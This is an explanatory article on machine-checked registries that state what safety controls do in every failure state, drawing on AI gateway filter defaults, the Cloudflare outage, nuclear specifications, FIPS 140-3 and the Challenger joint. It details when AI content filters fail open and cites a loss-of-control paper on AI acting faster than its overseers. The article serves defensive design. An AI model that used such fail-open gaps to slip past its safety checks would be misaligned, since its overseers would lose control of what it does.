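# Machine-checked registries of safety controls and their required behavior in every state

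## What is a control registry, and what must each entry say?

A control registry is a machine-readable list of the mechanisms that keep a system safe, such as filters, monitors, access checks and shutdown systems. In its strict form, each entry specifies what the mechanism must do in every condition it can be in, including when it times out, crashes, reads corrupt data or is switched off. Programs can then search the list for gaps and test the real mechanisms against it. The idea applies to both power stations and software. A chatbot filter is a convenient first example because several vendors publish what happens when their filters fail.

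### A filter that does not reply

Suppose a company screens requests to its chatbot with a classifier, a model that scores text for harm. A request reaches the chatbot only if its score is low enough. The classifier has two seconds to score each request. One afternoon, it gets more traffic than it can handle and fails to score a request in time. What happens to that request?

If the content filter on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models, is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply carries status code 200, the ordinary web code for success. A working filter that judged the same prompt harmful would have returned a 400 error and no text. The unfiltered reply otherwise looks normal, but its `content_filter_results` field contains an error object with the message "The contents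 are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

Vendors differ on what happens by default when a safety check fails to finish. LangWatch's gateway, software that relays traffic between an application and a model, allows 5 seconds for a check on a whole request or response and 50 milliseconds for a check on one chunk of a streamed answer. A check that cannot finish "is not a pass", and by default the gateway refuses the request. On LiteLLM's gateway, the default depends on the filter. According to *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, LiteLLM's instructions for connecting one filter, the request proceeds and the gateway logs that the filter failed to respond. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, which covers a different filter, lists refusal as the default. An operator who swaps one filter for the other therefore reverses what happens when the filter fails, without changing any failure setting.

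Fiddler has both defaults in one product. If the gateway cannot reach Fiddler's filter at all, the request stops. If the gateway reaches the filter but a check inside it times out, the request goes through, unless the operator has set a second option to "closed". (Fiddler's sample configuration does set it. Someone who deletes that line gets the other behavior.)

Somebody at least made these decisions and wrote them down, but something happens to the request even when nobody has decided what should happen. A program that calls a filter and receives nothing must carry on, raise an error or keep waiting, and waiting is also an outcome for the user.

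On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, sent its machines a faulty settings file for its bot detector, a model that scores whether each visitor is a person or a program. The file listed more than 200 traits for the model to use, but the software had room for only 200 and normally needed about 60. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that on the newer version of the company's routing software, an unhandled error crashed the program and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites with rules against bots flagged large numbers of legitimate visitors, while websites that ignored the score were unaffected. Nothing in Prince's account suggests that anyone had chosen these three outcomes. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) said that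 the saner default would have been to let the traffic pass with a passable classification, which is close to the opposite of what the newer software did.

### The vocabulary of failure

A *control* is a mechanism meant to prevent, limit or detect harm. A *control registry* records where each control applies, who owns it and what it must do in each state. A *state* is a condition the control or its surroundings can be in, such as working, timed out, crashed, running on old settings or switched off. When a control fails, it *fails open* if the activity it guards continues without it, *fails closed* if that activity stops, and *fails stale* if it cannot read new settings and keeps running on the last settings known to work.

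Failing stale requires old settings to fall back on, and there may be none. Cloudflare's rule, which it described in a May 2026 report on its repairs, is to use the last good configuration where possible and otherwise fail open or closed according to a review of each case. API7's gateways work similarly. A running gateway that loses contact with its management server keeps handling traffic with its last snapshot of settings, but one that restarts with no usable snapshot reports itself as not ready.

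The vocabulary is older than cloud software. The glossary of exida, an industrial safety firm, includes "fail close", "fail open" and "fail in place/last". The common term "fail safe" is better avoided in an entry because it is ambiguous. The *fail safe* definition from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a system that prevents damage to specified resources when it fails, though the failure "still might cause a security compromise". Slade (2006) notes in *Dictionary of Information Security* that security people sometimes take "fail safe" to mean failing open, so that access continues even for those who should not have it. If an entry required a door lock to "fail safe", one engineer could build a lock that opens on failure and another could build one that stays locked.

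### A filled-in entry

Here is an invented entry for the chatbot filter with the two-second limit.

```yaml
control: chat-request-filter
purpose: refuse requests for help with biological weapons
applies_to: [public app, programming interface, contractor tools]
does_not_apply_to: [file uploads]
owner: safeguards team
depends_on: [classifier service, settings store]
states:
  working: refuse if score is 0.8 or more, otherwise pass
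  no reply in 2 seconds: refuse, log, alert owner
  invalid reply: refuse, log, alert owner
  crashed: refuse, log, alert owner
  new settings unreadable: use last valid settings, alert owner
  no valid settings: refuse, log, alert owner
  switched off: pass, log every request, alert owner
may_switch_off: two duty managers acting together
longest_time_off: 60 minutes
test: every night, on each surface, delay the classifier by
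      3 seconds, send a harmless request, expect a refusal
```

The purpose line lets readers judge the rest of the entry. For example, refusing every request during an outage may be right for a control that blocks help with biological weapons but excessive for one that filters swear words.

Listing where a control applies is harder than it looks. For an AI model, these places are its *serving surfaces*, the routes by which people or programs reach it. On API7's gateway, filters never run on the file upload and download routes, regardless of how the operator has chosen to handle failures. A filter that would block a sentence in a chat message does not check the same sentence in a file. The usage records don't mark the missing check, so an operator who attaches a fail-closed filter gets no signal that these routes are uncovered. Microsoft's filtering system likewise excludes the prompts and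 outputs of audio models. Including a line for where the control does *not* apply makes whoever writes the entry consider such routes.

A control's owner is the contact in an emergency, and is also responsible for specifying what the control must do in each state, including when it fails, and for answering for those decisions. Cloudflare gives software owners a similar responsibility for releases. According to the company's description of its release process, each team that owns a piece of software on the network must define how to roll out a release, how to tell whether it has succeeded, and what to do if it goes wrong.

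Dependencies matter because controls can fail together. Cloudflare's customer login page relied on the company's own test for telling people from bots. Cloudflare reports that when the November outage took down that test, customers without an open session could not log in to change their settings, and security systems kept its staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Failing closed looks sensible for each of those access checks when its registry entry is read alone. A reader would have had to compare their `depends_on` lines to see that a single fault could lock out the people who had to fix it.

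The states need exact boundaries. "Timed out" needs a specific time limit, and "invalid reply" can cover many cases. LiteLLM counts a check as failed if the reply carries an error flag, even alongside a score, or if the score is missing, text, below 0, above 1, infinite or "not a number", a special value that computers produce when a calculation has no meaningful result. In most programming languages, testing whether "not a number" is at least 0.8 returns false, so a filter that checks only whether the score is at least 0.8 before refusing a request would let this one through and record a pass.

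TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, publishes something close to a small registry of required behavior. Operators choose among three strategies. "Enforce" blocks a request when the filter finds a violation and also when the filter itself fails. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the filter fails. "Audit" lets every request through and only logs violations. This is clear and much better than leaving the behavior undocumented, but it groups timeouts with provider outages, while a strict entry would list them separately.

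The word "refuse" can be too vague. LangWatch points out that if a filter stops a streamed answer halfway, the caller keeps the chunks already sent. An entry for such a filter would need a separate line for failure partway through an answer.

Each entry must also specify who may switch the control off, and for how long. People need this ability in emergencies. Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures that let certain people raise their own privileges to deal with a serious incident, and it concluded after the outages that too few people had access to these procedures. But people may forget that a control is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a flag intended for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of the AI developer Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms for eleven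 months. The invented entry guards against this by ending the permission after an hour and requiring logging to continue while the filter is off. These rules also have to be enforced. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes work on controls that stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

The test line gives a way to bring about one of the states and the expected result. It uses a harmless request because if a dangerous one were refused, nobody could tell whether the time limit or the score had caused the refusal. This entry tests only one of the seven states, and a serious entry would test all of them.

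### Four claims about an entry

Someone who points to an entry in a registry might be claiming any of four things.

1. The entry exists. This is cheap to establish and worth little alone. The Secure Controls Framework's *Fail Secure* is one row in a catalog of 1,534 controls, and it asks for mechanisms that make systems fail to a known state which the organization defines. That makes failure behavior a control in its own right, where a strict registry would put it in every entry. An organization could tick the row without having written down what any particular filter does after two seconds.
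2. The entry is complete: it has a required behavior for every state, and it lists every place where the control should run. The difficulty is that people have to draw up the list of states and places first. A program can find a listed state with no behavior beside it. It cannot find a file route that nobody thought of.
3. The running control matches the entry. Cloudflare's two versions of its routing software reacted differently to the same file, so a single line for "settings file too large" would have been false for at least one of them. Reading the registry cannot settle this. Somebody has to cause the failure, or wait for it, and look.
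4. The control reduces harm. A filter can refuse every request on every timeout, exactly as its entry requires, and still pass most dangerous requests on an ordinary day because its classifier is bad at recognizing them. A control with no entry anywhere might do a great deal of good.

Each step in this list needs its own evidence, and only the last concerns what happens to people. It is easy to go from "we have it written down" to "we are protected" without noticing.

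### Who declares, who enforces, who checks

A registry is a file, so it does not act on requests itself. Enforcement can come from *policy-as-code*, which is a set of rules written in a language that a program evaluates to allow, refuse or flag an action. For the chatbot filter, a rule in the gateway would refuse the request whenever the classifier's result was missing or invalid. A *conformance test* checks whether a component does what its specification requires. The nightly test with the three-second delay is an example.

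The registry declares each control's required behavior, policy-as-code enforces it, and the conformance test checks it. Keeping the three separate makes mistakes in the rules easier to catch. If an engineer mistypes the gateway rule so that it lets requests through on a timeout, a test derived from that rule would pass every night, but a test derived from the registry would fail on the first night. The program that evaluates the rules can also crash or time out, so it needs its own registry entry.

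Cloudflare has a similar system for its source code. Its engineers agree on standards and distill them into short rules. AI reviewers then compare every code change with the rules and send doubtful changes to a person. Cloudflare enforces the rules because, in its words, "rules without enforcement are suggestions". One of the standards reads: "Services MUST validate that upstream dependencies are in an expected state before processing." The reviewers check code before release, so they cannot show how a running service behaves when a dependency fails.

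No single text introduced the combination of all three, but related work exists. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile for each AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself. The profile states how much autonomy the agent has, the conditions it may operate in, the actions available to it, and the safety limits in force. The level of autonomy determines the response to failure, such as a handoff to a human, and the four parts together serve as a test specification. A set of these profiles is close to a registry with its tests attached, except that each profile describes an agent rather than a control.

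*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies system safety, the engineering study of how whole systems fail. It sets constraints, some of which cover what must happen after another constraint has been broken. For example, one constraint requires that human or automated oversight be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI system can take it. If the AI system has acted too fast for its overseers and losses have followed, the operators must halt it, audit everything it did during that time, repair the harm and change the architecture before running it again. Another constraint covers deployments that have become impossible to roll back or shut down safely. These constraints specify required behavior in failed states, but they are written for people to read. Turning them into entries that a program could check would take a lot of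 work, because someone would have to specify in numbers how fast the AI system and its overseers act.

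## Which industries already make safety systems declare what happens when they fail?

US nuclear plants have operated for decades under safety rules that specify exact numbers. Vendors that sell encryption to the US government must describe every state their product can be in, and NASA kept a list of the ways a Space Shuttle part could fail and kill the crew. These systems differ in what a written entry requires people to do and who can waive it.

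### Nuclear plants: an action and a deadline

Technical specifications are part of a US reactor's license and legally bind its operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a template for plants with Westinghouse reactors, *Standard Technical Specifications, Westinghouse Plants*. Each entry begins with a *limiting condition for operation* (LCO), which states a minimum requirement, such as the equipment that must work. It then lists the operating modes in which the condition applies, what staff must do if the plant does not meet it, and how long they have. The reactor produces power in mode 1 and starts up in mode 2. It is shut down at successively lower temperatures in modes 3, 4 and 5, and refueled in mode 6.

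The emergency core cooling system, for example, pumps water into the reactor if the normal coolant leaks away. It has two "trains", or separate sets of pumps and valves. Both must work in modes 1 to 3, and the entry has a line for each way the system can fail to meet that requirement.

| What is wrong | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One or both trains do not meet the requirements | Repair | 72 hours, or a time from the plant's risk-based program |
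| The repair misses its deadline | Go to mode 3, then mode 4 | 6 hours, then 12 hours in total |
| Less than one full train's flow is available | Go to LCO 3.0.3 | Immediately |

Staff get the 72 hours even if both trains are faulty, as long as the parts that still work can deliver one train's full flow. In mode 4, a separate entry applies and requires only one train.

LCO 3.0.3 is the default rule, which applies when staff miss the deadline for a required action, when an entry has no action for what has gone wrong, or when an entry refers them to it. Staff then have one hour to start shutting down. The reactor must reach mode 3 within 7 hours, mode 4 within 13 and mode 5 within 37. They can stop the shutdown early if they finish the repair or reach a mode in which the unmet condition no longer applies, which for the emergency cooling entry is mode 4. The fuel keeps giving off heat after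 the chain reaction ends, so even a prompt shutdown takes several steps that need working equipment.

A draft from TSTF, the industry's technical specifications task force, lists the entries that require staff to go straight to LCO 3.0.3. One covers the loss of every required leak monitor, and another covers the loss of two or more accumulators, tanks that hold emergency water under gas pressure.

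A control registry could copy this default in one line, such as "any other state: refuse", which would leave fewer gaps for a program to check for. But LCO 3.0.3 only fills in a missing action. If a piece of equipment has no entry at all, staff aren't directed to the default when it breaks.

The template also includes tests. For example, staff check valve positions every 31 days and check every 18 months that the emergency pumps start on a real or simulated signal. Plants can also set these intervals through a separate program. Skipping a test normally counts as failing to meet the condition, so unchecked equipment has the same status as broken equipment. However, staff who discover a missed test may delay declaring the condition unmet for up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. For an 18-month test, the delay could last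 another 18 months, though any delay beyond 24 hours requires a risk evaluation.

A plant that finds a deadline too strict ordinarily has to ask the NRC to amend its license. The NRC has prepared a model request for plants of another design, built by Combustion Engineering, that extends the repair time for one containment spray train from 72 hours to seven days. A notice from NRC (2006) offered the same group of plants a change that lets them avoid LCO 3.0.3 in some situations, based on a risk analysis the agency had approved two years earlier. Both changes loosened the rules in writing and in advance for every later occurrence, so nobody had to decide after equipment had already failed. These documents are evidence that detailed entries are practical to write, but they do not show that plants always follow them, because none records how often plants miss their deadlines.

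### Cryptographic modules: an error state that blocks output

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it and holds the keys. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module, and reviewers in a program run by NIST then decide whether to validate it.

The standard requires a *finite state model*, a description of every state the module can be in and the inputs that move it between states. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published such a model for its cryptographic library. When a program starts the library in its approved mode, the library runs self-tests. A typical self-test encrypts a fixed message and compares the result with the known answer. If the tests pass, the library enters normal operation. If it enters the error state, the only way out is to shut it down and restart it. The model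 also has a catch-all rule for "all other combinations of data and control inputs", which serves much the same purpose as LCO 3.0.3.

A faulty module might send out unencrypted data or weak keys, so the standard restricts what it can do in an error state. Under the test requirements from an older version of the standard, reproduced in Mozilla's *VE 09*, a module in an error state must perform no cryptographic operations and must block all data output. The vendor must document the self-tests and the error states they can lead to. Under FIPS 140-3, a module must also stop sending commands to other modules, both in the error state and during self-tests, according to atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024), a testing laboratory's list of the changes. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a consultancy's summary, lists another new requirement, that modules repeat self-tests periodically.

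The new version also relaxes one requirement by letting a vendor include a degraded mode, in which a module leaves the error state and continues with only some of its algorithms or services.

Here the module enforces the entry, so no manager has to make a decision during a failure. This can be inconvenient. Forcepoint's *Check the SMC Appliance self-tests* describes a security appliance that halts if its file system fails an integrity check. Administrators then cannot reach it over the network, so someone has to go to the machine.

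Validation also takes a long time. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had been validated under FIPS 140-3 by February 2024, about two years after the program began accepting them. That month, the program offered provisional validation to modules submitted before 2024. According to slides by Lawlor (2025), this did not shorten the wait much. In September 2025 the program still had 236 modules in process, with roughly 15 people to handle them, and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026.

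NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) listed 181 modules on 26 November 2026 and gave details of 173. Only 13 were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had joined the queue in the previous month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. NIST does not begin a review until the laboratory has paid a fee, so it may not be responsible for a long wait. Of the rest, 69 were under review and 71 were at the stage where reviewers' comments are addressed. For 51 of those 71, the laboratory had to act next.

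Validation can still be slow when the line is short, however. The vendor SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still in comment resolution more than six months later, not counting the earlier laboratory work. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. The time estimate is probably too long now, because it dates from when modules waited close to two years for a review to begin.

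The delay creates a problem for patches. A validation covers one version of a module, so if the vendor fixes a flaw, the fixed version lacks validation until it has gone through the process too. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has a separate route for changes that are not relevant to security, but a repair to the encryption code is unlikely to qualify. In the meantime, an agency that must use validated modules can run either the validated version with the known flaw or the repaired version without validation, and an auditor who checks only for the certificate would pass only the flawed version.

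Modules validated under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, are in a worse position because, as Lawlor reported, vendors could no longer submit them for revalidation by October 2025. Under NIST's timetable (2022), agencies could still rely on these modules until 21 September 2026 and can keep them in existing systems after that. A vendor could repair a flaw found in early 2026 but not have the repair validated under the old standard.

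It is unclear how often agencies leave a flaw in place to keep a certificate, because NIST lists dates and vendors but not flaws. Its November list includes five modules for Ubuntu 22.04, an operating system released in April 2022, but doesn't distinguish first validations from updates. NIST is also trying to automate parts of the process. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes a demonstration server and a series of status reports, and NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* sorts the test requirements by the kind of document they depend on. The finite state model is one of those documents, so speeding up the tests requires dealing with it too.

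### The Space Shuttle: a rank and a waiver

NASA's list started from *failure modes and effects analysis*. Engineers took each Shuttle component, worked out the ways it could fail, and traced the effect of each failure under the worst conditions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the resulting ranks. Criticality 1 meant the failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and criticality 3 covered everything else. An "R" marked a part with a backup, so a 1R part endangered the crew only if its backup also failed.

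Shuttle subsystems, with a few exceptions such as the primary structure, had to be "fail-safe", an ambiguous term that NASA used to mean that the Shuttle could suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. A component that didn't meet this requirement was rated criticality 1, went on the Critical Items List and needed a waiver before it could fly. The rating indicated how bad a failure would be. Its biggest difference from a nuclear entry is that it set no required action or deadline for someone who found signs that the failure was beginning.

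The best-known entry covers a joint in the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and each joint between them had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close. NASA still ranked the joint 1R in November 1980. The same entry stated that nobody could verify that the backup ring would work once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. When investigators later showed this wording to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the Shuttle program, he replied, "I would call it [criticality] 1."

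New tests in 1982 persuaded managers at Marshall, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, and in December they changed the rank to criticality 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. Three years later, a leak destroyed Challenger and killed its crew.

The flights continued anyway. In March 1983, the Commission found, program manager Glynn Lunney approved the change after a phone call with Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, without convening the board that normally handled such decisions. His approval allowed a waiver of the fail-safe requirement, which L. Michael Weeks at NASA headquarters signed on 28 March, a week before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that the launch could go ahead. Weeks denied this and recalled that people in the program considered the booster one of their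 smaller worries.

One problem was that managers did not believe the new rank. Lunney testified that he had expected the backup ring to work except in an extreme case. Much of the paperwork also kept the old rank. Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

Each entry on the list also carried a "retention rationale", the argument for flying the part as it was. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) examined the rationale for the booster joint. That rationale cited successful test firings and the record of an Air Force rocket, the Titan III, with a presumably similar joint. It omitted the differences between the two designs, a failure in a burst test and hot-gas damage to an O-ring on the second Shuttle flight. Nobody updated it as more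 damage appeared. The engineers responsible for a design generally wrote its rationale themselves, and the Council found no independent assessment that weighed all the evidence.

A second safeguard failed in 1985. In June, engineers inspected a different joint, at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded the backup. Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint*, NASA's term for an open problem serious enough to justify not launching, and then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required the project to report launch constraints to the program office above it, but the people there apparently did not know about this one.

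People disagreed about what the constraint required. Brian Russell, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, thought it barred any launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy thought it required the project to present its data at the review before each flight. A 1980 Marshall letter allowed either a fix or "sufficient rationale" for expecting no repeat, so people could always offer a rationale instead of a fix.

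The rationale in this case was a stronger leak test, in which technicians would pump air between the rings at 200 pounds per square inch to find any ring that did not seal. But the high-pressure air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas, so the test was probably damaging the seals it was meant to check. As NASA raised the nozzle test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leaks at the nozzle O-rings rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. The number of flights was small, but Mulloy and Russell both accepted that the test could cause holes.

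In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Russell told the Commission that he proposed this "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called this a mistake, since he had meant to keep the problem open. Because of the closure, the constraint did not come up in the final review. Challenger launched on 28 January with its joints at an estimated 31°F. A joint between two cases of the right booster failed, and the seven people on board died.

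The joint's entry also did not cover cold temperatures. The analysis behind the 1982 entry had considered the joint's shape but not the rubber's temperature. In a 1985 bench test, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. All four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage or leaks, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

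### Who can set an entry aside

| System | Who can grant an exception | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technical specifications | The NRC, ordinarily by amending the license | Staff have a fixed time to repair the fault or shut the reactor down |
| FIPS 140-3 | Nobody while the module is failing; NIST can validate a waiting module provisionally | The module blocks its own output |
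| Critical Items List | Shuttle managers, with approval from NASA headquarters | Managers waive the requirement or hold the launch |

Managers at two levels above Mulloy signed the 1983 waiver, but they relied on much the same argument, from the people who had designed the joint. An approver with separate evidence would have been more useful than another senior signature. The 1985 constraint had even less protection, because the manager who imposed it could also lift it.

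Outside approval has its own drawback, as the cryptography queue shows. If every exception needs the same few people, they will either take a long time or stop reading closely. NASA faced the same problem after the accident. It reworked its failure analyses, and the number of criticality 1 and 1R items grew sharply, while only headquarters could approve a waiver for any of them. In a letter to NASA's administrator, a National Academies committee advised headquarters to concentrate on the most dangerous items and delegate the rest.

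How an exception ends also matters. A nuclear plant leaves the 72-hour condition by repairing the train or switching to a mode that doesn't require it, and an inspector can check either one, whereas an argument could be enough to end the Shuttle's constraint. The comparison with a chatbot filter is limited, because these examples don't come from software and a filter is much easier to repair than a rocket booster. But it does show that the invented filter entry from the previous section is missing a rule. The entry lets two duty managers switch the filter off for 60 minutes, and nothing stops them from switching it off again as soon as that time ends.

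## How can a program check that no state has been left out?

If people write a control's required behavior as a table of conditions, a program can use simple logic to check the table for gaps. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a way of writing such tables in the 1970s for the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. In 1979, it published the requirements for the aircraft's flight software as a model for other projects. Engineers have since used the method, called Software Cost Reduction (SCR), on a submarine communications system and on the shutdown system of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada.

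### Two rules for every row

An SCR specification has a separate table for each output of the system. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) uses the example of a simplified reactor control that injects coolant when water pressure is too low, unless an operator has overridden it.

| Water pressure | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
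|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | always | never |
| Too low | overridden | not overridden |

Each row covers one or more *modes*, which are named groups of situations. Each column after the first covers one value of the output, and the cells hold conditions. If the conditions in a row are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the row must satisfy two rules, in which ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

- Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ = true
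- Consistency: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ = false, for every two different conditions in the row

At least one condition must hold in every case, and no two may hold at once, a rule Heitmeyer and colleagues call disjointness. Each column stands for a different output value, so two conditions that hold at once always conflict.

A single missing word can break both rules. Heitmeyer and colleagues show a faulty version of the second row that lacks the word "not", so both cells read "overridden". If the operator has overridden the injection, the table requires it to be both on and off. If the operator has not, the table gives no required behavior, although the pressure is too low and the core needs coolant.

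The checking program looks for a case that breaks one of the rules and, if there is one, displays the case and its place in the table. It does this without running the reactor control.

### A filter and a logger

The invented chatbot filter refuses requests that score 0.8 or more for harm, and it refuses everything if no score arrives within two seconds. While it is switched off, requests pass and a logger records them, but the logger can fail too. Here is a first attempt at a table that combines the logger with three of the filter's states. "Working" means that a valid score arrived in time.

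| Filter | Pass the request if | Refuse the request if |
|---|---|---|
| Working | score below 0.8 and logger up | score 0.8 or more |
| No reply in 2 seconds | never | always |
| Switched off | always | logger down |

The table looks reasonable, and each cell is easy to defend. The author of the top row wanted a record of every request that passes. In the bottom row, one engineer copied "always" from the original entry, and another later added that nothing should pass without a log while the filter is off.

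Now apply the rules. Write *s* for the score and *L* for "the logger is up". In the top row, coverage requires

(s < 0.8 ∧ L) ∨ (s ≥ 0.8) = true

and this fails when *s* is 0.3 and the logger is down. The table has no behavior for a harmless request that reaches a working filter during a logger outage. The middle row passes both checks. The bottom row satisfies coverage, because "always" includes every case, but it breaks consistency. When the filter is off and the logger is down, both conditions hold, so the gateway must pass the request and refuse it.

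| Filter | Pass the request if | Refuse the request if |
|---|---|---|
| Working | score below 0.8 | score 0.8 or more |
| No reply in 2 seconds | never | always |
| Switched off | logger up | logger down |

This version passes both checks in every row. A program can find the two faults, but it can't choose the repairs. Refusing every request during a logger outage would also have made the top row complete and consistent, but then a broken logger would stop the whole chatbot. This version lets those requests through because the filter is still screening them. In the bottom row, the log is the only protection left, so this version refuses requests when the log fails.

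Whether the top row is complete also depends on which values *s* can take. One of the row's two conditions always holds for a number between 0 and 1, but neither holds for the special value "not a number". The program therefore needs a declared list or range of values for every variable, and its result can be wrong if a declaration is wrong.

### Too many combinations to list

A person could check that table by hand, but a real service has more controls. Six controls with five states each have 5⁶, or 15,625, possible joint states. If requests arrive through three serving surfaces and the right behavior may differ between them, there are 46,875 cases to check. At one minute per case, that would take a person about 20 working weeks, and a seventh five-state control would multiply the work by five.

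Even this assumes that the three surfaces share one set of controls. If each surface runs its own copies and the copies can fail separately, there are 18 mechanisms with about 3.8 trillion joint states.

The easiest remedy is a default rule, such as the one that starts a nuclear plant's shutdown when no listed action applies. SCR also uses a default in some of its tables, which list the events that change an output. If none of those events happens, the output keeps its old value. These tables are complete by definition, so the program does not check them for missing cases.

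Grouping states reduces the work further. In the reactor example, the water pressure can take 2,001 values, but the specification sorts them into three modes, and the program checks each row of a table separately. Having one table per output also helps. If only the filter and the logger affect whether a request passes, that table has 25 combinations, whatever states the other four controls are in. However, people may group states that need different responses. For example, someone might group "timed out" and "crashed" as "no score", although a timeout may be worth retrying and a crash may not.

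A program called a solver can decide whether any combination of values makes a logical formula true. To check coverage, it searches for a state in which none of the conditions holds, without checking the states one at a time. For example, if a rule refuses every request when the filter has timed out, the solver can treat all 3,125 combinations of the other five controls as covered in one step. *Automated SMT-based Consistency Checking of Industrial Critical Requirements*, by Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues, applies this approach to industrial requirements. It uses SMT solvers, which can also handle arithmetic, such as comparing a score with a threshold.

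A solver's running time can still grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Heitmeyer and colleagues expected this to be rare in practice because grouping keeps each formula short, and they tested the idea on the A-7.

### Errors that two review teams missed

The A-7's flight program had more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. Two teams carefully reviewed a revised version of its requirements before publication, one made up of computer scientists at the laboratory, including Labaw, and the other of the engineers who maintained the program. Heitmeyer and colleagues then ran their checker on the same document.

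| What the program checked | Problems reported | How many were real |
|---|---|---|
| 36 condition tables, for coverage and consistency | 19 | 17 |
| 3 tables of mode changes, for consistency only | 57 | Many, but a few probably involve impossible events |

The whole analysis took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation. To find the 57 overlaps, the program examined 4,319 pairs of conditions, well over half of which were simple enough to check without the solver. On average, each pair had about six parts that mattered.

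All 17 real errors in the condition tables were missing cases. Heitmeyer and colleagues argue convincingly that reviewers had left missing cases but no conflicts because a reader can find a conflict by comparing two cells in the same row. To find a missing case, the reader must know every value a variable can take, and the document gave those values elsewhere or, in several cases, not at all. Nine of the errors concerned one variable, Slewing, which had three possible values although the tables covered only two.

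Three other errors arose because a revision of the document increased the number of values for the phases of steering from three to four but left some tables unchanged. A control registry would have the same problem whenever an engineer added a state to a control. If the list of states were in the same file as the required behaviors, a program could check the file after every edit and report any state that had no required behavior.

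The conflicts in the mode tables, one of which was more than 14 pages long, were harder to spot by eye. In one case, the navigation system could enter either of two modes when its Doppler radar came on, if the latitude was between 70 and 80 degrees, an alignment stage was unfinished, a switch was in a particular position and the aircraft's present position had not been entered. Many of the overlaps in another table came from the prose documents it was based on. Writing the requirements as a table had not removed the ambiguity, but it meant that a program could find it automatically.

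At Darlington, people did these checks by hand, on documents that weighed 40 kilograms. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of inspecting the tables at millions of dollars. The computer scientist David Parnas observed that the reviewers spent too much energy on simple properties, which distracted them from harder questions about safety. That seems a better argument for automation than the cost, since a program can check coverage, but people still have to judge whether a reactor should shut down.

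### Four million false alarms

TCAS II monitors for other aircraft on a possible collision course and directs evasive action. Its specification is a little over 400 pages long and is written in RSML, a language similar to SCR. In the mid-1990s, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson developed coverage and consistency checks for RSML. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, the checks found errors in TCAS II that an extensive manual review had missed, though they don't say how many.

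It also produced false alarms, which Czerny and Heimdahl did count in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*. They compared the condition under which TCAS II downgrades a nearby aircraft to ordinary traffic with the condition under which it treats the aircraft as a threat. The program reported more than four million combinations in which both conditions could hold.

None of these combinations could occur. Two parts of the specification tracked whether the other aircraft was reporting its altitude, and the program treated them as unrelated even though one determined the other. Czerny and Heimdahl added this fact, switched on some routines for simple reasoning and ran the program again, and it found no conflict. They also tried a theorem prover, a slower but more accurate tool. It finished in 45 seconds when given the added fact, but they had to stop it after more than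 a day when they left the fact out.

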